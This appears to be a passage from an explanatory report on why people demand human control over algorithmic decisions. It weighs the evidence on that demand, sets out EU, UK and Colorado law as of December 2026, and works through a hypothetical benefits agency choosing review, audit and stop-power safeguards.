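People may demand human control because of dangers or principles that an average error rate leaves out, so a mismatch between demand and error rates does not prove that the demand is misplaced. This is the most serious objection to both tests. Slovic's research partly supports it, because a count of expected deaths can hide a hazard's real potential for catastrophe. Researchers could measure some of these risks, but people's other concerns are value judgments, which more data can inform but not settle.

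| What people may care about | What researchers can measure | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disasters | How likely they are and how many people they would harm | Whether 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate deaths |
| Correlated failure | How many decisions depend on the same software, and how quickly someone would notice a fault | How many extra everyday errors to accept to avoid one very large failure |
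| Someone to hold responsible | Whether officials who answer for mistakes make fewer, and whether victims get compensation | Whether a person ought to answer for a decision even if this prevents no errors |
| A chance to contest a decision | How many wrong decisions an appeal corrects, and how long it takes | Whether people deserve a hearing that won't change the result |
| Distrust of whoever runs the system | The operator's record, and whether outsiders can check its figures | Who should hold this kind of power, however competent they are |

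Rare disasters can change which option is safer. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis drives 10 billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 120 deaths over that distance, and the fleet causes half as many, saving 60 lives. But a cyberattack or a faulty update could make cars crash everywhere at once and kill 3,000 people. The fleet is safer overall only if the chance of such a disaster is below 2% a year (60 / 3,000).

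Crash statistics can't rule out a 2% annual chance of disaster, because at that rate there would be about a 90% chance of five years without one. Engineers can narrow the estimate by attacking test cars and by checking how many cars receive an update before anyone has tried it on a few. They can't tell a city whether to regard a death in a disaster as twice as bad as a death in an ordinary crash, but if it does, the limit falls from 2% to 1% a year.

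People also seem to count a decision as wrong if someone has deliberately tampered with it. Participants in the study by Bosri and colleagues regarded manipulated and unfair results as failures of accuracy. By this standard, a test in which nobody tries to deceive the program would understate its error rate. An agency can measure the difference by hiring people to try to fool the program, and it should test its human officers the same way.

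Probabilities alone can't explain some reactions to harm. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Koehler and Gershoff on what they called betrayal aversion. People preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. This implies they considered harm caused by the vaccine at least 100 times as bad as the same harm when the vaccine failed to prevent it (1 / 0.01). Someone who feels this way about a car sold as a safety improvement may reject it even if she believes every statistic. Whether a government should honor such a strong preference is debatable, because doing so would lead to more deaths.

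Some people fear that a single fault in an automated system will cause harm across many decisions. That fear better supports a demand for the power to stop the system than a demand for human review of each decision, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't contain such a fault.

The demand for someone to hold responsible is partly about safety, because people who expect to answer for mistakes may take more care. But the human closest to an error may take the blame for a fault in the software or the company's procedures, as can easily happen to the safety driver in a self-driving car. Legally requiring the system's operator to compensate victims could make someone responsible without involving a human in each decision, but it would not satisfy people who believe that only a person should send someone to jail.

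The wish for a say also seems separate from fear. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Riding in a self-driving car made people trust the technology more, but those who had ridden in one were as likely to want this say as those who had not. An appeal that never corrects an error could meet part of this wish, but it would not reduce actual risk.

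Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and many people who know the industry have similar doubts. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who work in business. Distrust can also be a good reason to doubt a reported error rate, because it often comes from the company that runs the system. Independent checks, like the insurers' study of Waymo, can resolve this doubt, but not the objection that a private company should not control the city's taxis even if it does so safely.

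Bansak and Paulson's experiment gives some idea of how much these considerations matter to people. Whether a university or a private firm had developed the algorithms had limited influence on participants' choices. When the judge and the algorithm performed equally well, participants chose the judge only 53.8% of the time. If responsibility and the chance to contest a decision were decisive for most people, they should have chosen the judge much more often. But the profiles did not mention responsibility, contesting decisions, or the risk of a large shared failure, so participants may not have thought about them, or may have assumed that defendants could appeal in both cases.

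Researchers could find out by adding four randomly varied features to the profiles: whether a defendant can appeal to a judge, who pays for a wrongful detention, whether outsiders have checked the figures, and how many courts rely on the same system. If the option to appeal makes people as willing to choose the algorithm as the judge, they probably wanted a chance to contest the decision. If most of those who favored the judge still do with all the safeguards in place, they may simply believe that a person should make this decision.

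## Deciding how much weight the demand gets and how to meet it

Some demands for human control rest on mistakes about risk, and others on values that people would hold whatever the error rate. A government has to decide which demands to act on, then find a form of control that gives people what they want and whose drawbacks they would accept.

### Which objections survive a better algorithm

Sunstein and Gaffe trace algorithm aversion to five main causes. The table lists them, with a rough judgment of how much of each would remain if the public knew that careful tests had shown an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

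| Cause of the aversion | What remains once people know that the algorithm is better |
|---|---|
| A wish to run one's own life | All of it, if the decision would otherwise be one's own |
| A moral or emotional objection to judgment by a machine | The moral objection, if people still hold it after thinking it over |
| A belief that experts know things the algorithm doesn't | Nothing on average, but it can still be true in particular cases |
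| Not knowing why algorithms work well | Very little |
| Forgiving people's mistakes more readily than a machine's | Very little, unless the mistake points to a fault that affects many decisions |

The wish to run one's own life is a weak reason to demand human control over benefit claims, because without the algorithm an official, rather than the claimant, would decide. The same wish can also favor the algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people who find medical or financial decisions stressful may be glad to leave them to a program.

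The moral objection is the hardest to assess. Sunstein and Gaffe think it may be a rule of thumb that people have not thought through. They ask whether people would still insist on human screeners for travelers if an algorithm were more accurate and discriminated less. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that arguments based on the flaws of human decisions don't fully take into account the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. This reply is more convincing for sentencing, where a judge may rightly show mercy, than for benefits eligibility, where an official who bends an income limit out of sympathy treats other claimants unfairly.

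Explaining why an algorithm works should help people who reject it out of ignorance, but Sunstein and Gaffe warn that it may also encourage them to overrule it. Suppose staff are right 80% of the time on their own and 90% of the time with a program, which they use for half of their decisions. Their overall accuracy is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%.

An explanation then persuades them to use the program for 70% of decisions. But they now feel confident enough to overrule it more often, and their accuracy with the program falls to 85%. Overall accuracy becomes

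0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 80% = 83.5%.

The program has become more popular, but the decisions have worsened. Sunstein and Gaffe consider the net effect of such explanations an open question.

### Values in the public's sense of risk

Slovic showed that dread and unfamiliarity shape how people judge a hazard, and later writers disagree about what officials should do with such judgments. Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), their review of a book by Sunstein, that people's views of risk express their ideas of a good society, so leaving regulation to experts shielded from politics would shut those ideas out. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that people are often simply wrong about the facts, and that a democracy should respond to their values, not their errors.

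An agency can partly satisfy both sides by putting values into the risk estimate. If people consider a death in a disaster twice as bad as an ordinary death, the agency can give it twice the weight in the estimate. It should not then give the public's fear of disasters extra weight in the final decision, because that would count the same concern twice. The belief that only a person should judge another person doesn't concern a harm that the agency could add to the estimate, so the agency has to treat it as a separate reason and find out what people would give up to have a person decide.

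### A fair hearing

Research on procedural justice gives officials a reason to meet the demand for human control even where it would not reduce errors. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their experiences with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, largely regardless of whether they got the result they wanted. They judged fairness by whether they could state their case and whether the official seemed neutral and treated them with respect.

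These standards don't all favor a human when applied to automated decisions. A person can listen and show respect, but a program may seem more neutral, as it did to people who lost a dispute in Choi and Chao's experiments. A process might therefore seem fairer if a program decides and a person hears objections than if either handled everything alone.

The obvious danger is a hearing that changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people thought a procedure was fairer if they could give their opinion, even after the decision was final. An agency could exploit this by hiring friendly staff to listen to complaints about a bad program. AMA similarly advises developers to give AI empathetic language and a natural voice to win trust. Both methods would work as well for a harmful system as for a good one. An agency that offers hearings should therefore publish how often they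 change the result, so that people can judge whether to ask for one.

### A right to a human decision

If a human hearing matters so much, the law could guarantee one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four arguments for such a right and concludes that none of them justifies it in general:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- The person affected might need a human in order to take part in the decision and to exchange reasons.
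- A machine might fail to give reasons or to consider each case individually.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq also questions how sharply human and machine decisions differ. People choose the data and design the program, so a human is always involved. He suggests that the dispute is about when the human takes part. A claimant who demands a human usually wants somebody to look at her case after the program has processed it, and knowing that engineers made careful choices when they built the program won't satisfy her.

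He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A program is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of every 100 defendants it gives a 20% risk of missing court, about 20 would miss it.

Huq's own example of Catherine Taylor shows what this right would leave out. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until a conscientious person looked into it. A program can be well calibrated over thousands of cases and still be wrong about Taylor, and she could hardly prove a statistical fault from her own file. A right to accurate programs also needs a way to correct individual mistakes.

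Shany (2023) finds that campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Opinion polls can provide evidence only of the political support. They can't show that automated decisions cause a problem, or that a right to a human decision would solve it.

### When a majority insists

The democratic reply to these doubts is that if most people have wanted human control for years, the officials who work for them should provide it, whether or not law professors find the arguments convincing. Citizens don't normally have to prove that a policy reduces errors before they can vote for it.

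Meeting the demand for human control can do harm, as it did in Flint, Michigan, where the city had been using a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. According to Huq, the tool was highly effective, but in 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from the community and let people choose where to dig, with a far lower success rate. Residents had reason to distrust what officials told them about their water. But every needless hole delayed the replacement of a dangerous pipe somewhere else, so the preference of some households left others at risk for longer.

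The main reply to the democratic argument is that a majority's preference may not be settled if people haven't been told the trade-offs. Nobody knows whether Flint's residents would have insisted if they had seen both success rates beforehand. Most of the 2026 polls mentioned no cost or error rate. When Bansak and Paulson gave people performance figures, only a slight majority preferred a judge to an equally good algorithm. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that preferences for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for AI decisions.

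Sunstein and Gaffe, however, cite a study in which a high percentage of people clearly preferred either humans or algorithms and did not change their minds when given brief information favoring one or the other. Brief information is a weak test, and some participants may not have believed it. But if people have heard the figures from a source they trust, have had time to discuss them and still want a human, it is no longer fair to object that they are uninformed.

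A government should also consider who would be harmed if it met the demand. Most voters never claim housing assistance, so a majority could demand slow human decisions and leave a minority to wait for them. The demand should get the most weight when the people subject to the decisions share it and still hold it after learning how many extra errors or weeks of delay human control would bring. It should get little weight if it disappears once they learn this. If a majority insists on human control but the evidence may change, a legislature can adopt a rule for a few years and then vote on it again.

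### What each form of control can do

Governments often meet the demand by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this requirement is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they usually can't. A signature is enough to satisfy the first kind, officials with discretion often override outputs they should have accepted, and nobody has found a reliable way to make their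 involvement meaningful.

Green thinks policies that require human oversight can do harm by creating a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty program. When something goes wrong, the official who signed off becomes the scapegoat. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case for the algorithm.

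Supporters of human oversight can fairly reply that human checks sometimes work, as when law students caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes in debt cases. Green can accept this, since he asks for evidence and doesn't reject every check. Supporters can also reply that people want oversight for reasons other than accuracy, so a hearing can have value even if it corrects few errors. Public review can fail too. The Australian government continued Robodebt for years despite heavy criticism, so scrutiny needs to come with a power to stop the system.

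The choice of form should therefore depend on what people want and on what the agency can make work.

| Form | What it offers people | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully automated decisions | A person judges them | Staff time in every case, and any accuracy lost | Staff sign whatever the program produces |
| Human approval of each case | Protection from a mistake in their own case | Staff time and delay | Reviewers miss errors or spoil right outputs |
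| Limited adjustment | A say for those who use the program | Very little | The limit is too tight to correct a serious error |
| Human review on request | A hearing and a chance to contest the result | Staff time for each request | People who don't ask get no help |
| Audit and a power to stop | Protection from a fault that affects everybody | Regular tests and a backup system | Nobody with the power is willing to use it |

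A ban on fully automated decisions is the most direct answer to people who object to machines judging them. But it can force staff to spend time approving claims that no one would dispute. Few people mind if software pays them promptly, so an agency can avoid much of this work by banning only automated refusals. People who fear that the software will waste public money might still object, so the agency would need to check some payments.

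Human approval often fails because reviewers have too little time. Green says in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that reviewers tend to have many cases and a tight schedule. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Under the plan, an AI tool drafts a recommendation and a human referee reviews it. A referee who agrees signs the decision, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation could help the department find faults in the tool, but it also gives a busy referee another reason to sign. The department could remove that incentive by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

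Limited adjustment mainly suits staff, who may accept a program more readily if they can change its output slightly. It gives claimants no power, and it makes little sense for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

Review on request costs much less than having a person approve every case, and it gives people a hearing, but it relies on them to ask. Someone who is ill, reads the language poorly or assumes the computer must be right may never ask. People who were paid by mistake won't ask either, so an agency learns almost nothing about wrongful payments from appeals. It can make the first group more likely to ask by letting them request a review with one phone call and promising that the review won't leave them worse off.

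An audit can find a fault that no individual reviewer would notice, and a power to stop the program can keep the fault from spreading, but neither gives a rejected claimant her money. The power is also useless without a fallback. If an agency has dismissed its caseworkers, switching the program off would stop every payment, so its director will hesitate even when the audit results are alarming. Deciding in advance which result will trigger a suspension helps, as does giving the power to somebody who didn't choose the program.

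### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union's main rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Anyone who relies on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

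The word "solely" seems to let an organization escape the rule by adding a person at the end. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on December 7, 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it risky to rely on a routine signature, but it doesn't settle how much work a caseworker must do when she reviews her own agency's program, because the case involved two separate companies.

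Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed a revision that EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, says would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Liberties, another campaign group, links such changes to automated welfare decisions and the Dutch benefits scandal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states later dropped the change to Article 22 from a draft compromise. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on a position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing article remained in force in December.

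Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. This requirement did not yet apply in December 2026 because an amendment that took effect on July 27 had postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, justice and access to essential services, as DLA Piper explains, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the first group, including human oversight, are otherwise unchanged.

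The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Act also has a gap that matters for welfare. It covers AI systems, and a simple rule written by people probably doesn't count as one. A formula like Robodebt's could therefore fall outside Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it.

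The United Kingdom has largely dropped the EU-style ban on significant decisions made without a human. Since February 5, 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, organizations may generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organization can't avoid these duties just by having someone sign off.

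Colorado made a similar choice in May 2026, when it repealed its 2024 AI law before the law took effect. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It applies when a program "materially influence[s]" an important decision about a consumer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. This test is broader than "solely" because a company can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision with the program's advice.

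The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and that companies no longer have to assess their systems' impact every year. Rejected applicants can ask for a review, but the law does less to uncover a fault that affects all of them.

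### An agency with 100,000 claims a year

This example, with invented figures, shows how to choose a form of control in response to a stated demand. A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 claims a year for a heating allowance, 70,000 of them from people who qualify. It wants to use a program that it has tested against its caseworkers on the same past claims.

The agency first surveys 2,000 residents, making sure to include many recent claimants. When asked a general question, 78% say a human should stay in control. When asked to choose between specific arrangements, 12% want caseworkers to decide without the program, 41% want a caseworker to approve every refusal, 35% want a review on request, and 12% would let the program decide alone. Follow-up questions suggest that most people fear being wrongly refused and having nobody listen to them. Few object to a program that pays claims.

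The agency then estimates the risk. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 7% of people who qualify and wrongly pay 6% of those who don't. The program wrongly refuses 4% and wrongly pays 5%. Each year it refuses 31,300 claims, 2,800 of them wrongly, and makes 1,500 wrongful payments.

Three human checks are possible:

- *Review on request.* A quarter of wrongly refused people ask for one, as do 5% of those refused correctly. The reviewer spends an hour on each case, corrects 80% of the wrongful refusals she sees and mistakenly reverses 4% of the correct ones.
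- *Approval of every refusal.* A caseworker spends ten minutes on the file. He overrides 40% of the wrongful refusals and 3% of the correct ones.
- *Approval of doubtful refusals.* The program marks 6,000 refusals in which income is irregular or a document is missing. These include 1,600 of the 2,800 wrongful ones. A caseworker spends half an hour on each and telephones the claimant. Because he learns facts that the program lacked, he overrides 70% of the wrongful refusals and 3% of the correct ones.

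A caseworker takes half an hour to decide a claim without the program. The agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment, so the harm in the table is three times the number of wrongful refusals plus the number of wrongful payments.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Harm | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide; review on request | 3,920 | 1,856 | 13,616 | 52,600 |
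| Program decides alone | 2,800 | 1,500 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Program decides; review on request | 2,240 | 1,557 | 8,277 | 2,100 |
| Caseworker approves every refusal; review on request | 1,344 | 2,410 | 6,442 | 7,000 |
| Caseworker approves doubtful refusals; review on request | 1,344 | 1,689 | 5,721 | 4,800 |

Checking only the doubtful refusals prevents as many wrongful refusals as checking every refusal, with fewer wrongful payments and about 2,200 fewer hours of work. This assumes that caseworkers catch 70% of the wrongful refusals among the doubtful cases by phoning. If they caught only 40%, the harm would be 6,873, somewhat more than with a quick check of every refusal. The agency should test the 70% figure in a trial before relying on it.

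The agency then tests whether people who know the figures would accept these arrangements, describing one arrangement to each of four random groups of 500 residents. In the respective groups, 74% accept having a person approve every refusal, 71% accept having a person approve doubtful refusals, 55% accept decisions by caseworkers, and 52% accept review on request alone. The three-point gap between the first two could easily be due to chance, so the agency chooses to have a person approve doubtful refusals, with a review for anyone who asks.

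The agency has not given the 78% everything their first answer seemed to demand. Going back to caseworkers would mean 2,576 more wrongful refusals a year, and few residents wanted to go back even before they knew this. The agency publishes the figure so that anyone who disagrees can argue about whether the extra refusals are acceptable. For claimants who still want a caseworker from the start, it is trying out that option in one district and telling them that caseworkers make more mistakes.

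The program would refuse 25,300 claims before any human saw them. In an EU country, the agency would therefore need a law that authorizes this and contains safeguards. If the legislature refused to pass one, caseworkers would have to take a real part in all 31,300 refusals, and in the payments too if payments count as significant decisions.

The agency also needs protection from a fault that affects everyone. Every three months, auditors collect full documents for 400 randomly chosen refusals by the program, including those that a caseworker later overrode. They expect about 36 to be wrong. If they find more than 60, an independent board suspends automated refusals until engineers have found the cause. An audit would almost never find that many by chance if the error rate hadn't changed, and if the rate doubled, a single audit would catch it more than nine times in ten. But the program can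 refuse almost 8,000 people in three months, so engineers also run a set of past claims with known answers after every software update. The agency keeps enough trained caseworkers to take over the most urgent claims.

After the launch, it monitors four more figures.

| Figure | Expected value | What should worry the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate for doubtful refusals | 21% | A sharp fall while audits find as many program errors as before |
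| Share of overrides that were right | 89% | A value near 25% |
| Appeal results | 1,838 requests, of which 21% succeed | More successes, or fewer requests from people the program wrongly refused |
| Public acceptance | 71% | A fall among claimants, even if the overall figure is steady |

The override rate means little by itself. If it drops from 21% to 5%, the program may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its decisions. The audits can show which happened. If the program's error rate hasn't changed, the agency should reduce the caseload and reconsider how it trains reviewers.

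To find out whether overrides were right, a second caseworker decides a random sample of the same claims without seeing the first decision. The warning level is 25% because a right override prevents a harm of 3 and a wrong one causes a harm of 1, so the check prevents as much harm as it causes when one override in four is right. An agency that gave both errors equal weight would need at least half of the overrides to be right.

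A fall in appeals may mean only that people have given up. The auditors can call everyone they find was wrongly refused, correct the decision and ask whether they knew they could appeal. If far fewer than a quarter of these people had asked for a review, the agency should make the refusal letter clearer or offer help by telephone.

To measure public acceptance, the agency asks the same question every year, alongside the current error figures, and reports claimants' answers separately. If acceptance falls while errors stay low, it should find out why before hiring more reviewers. The remedy is an outside audit if people have lost confidence in the agency's figures, or faster phone calls if claimants have been waiting three weeks for one.
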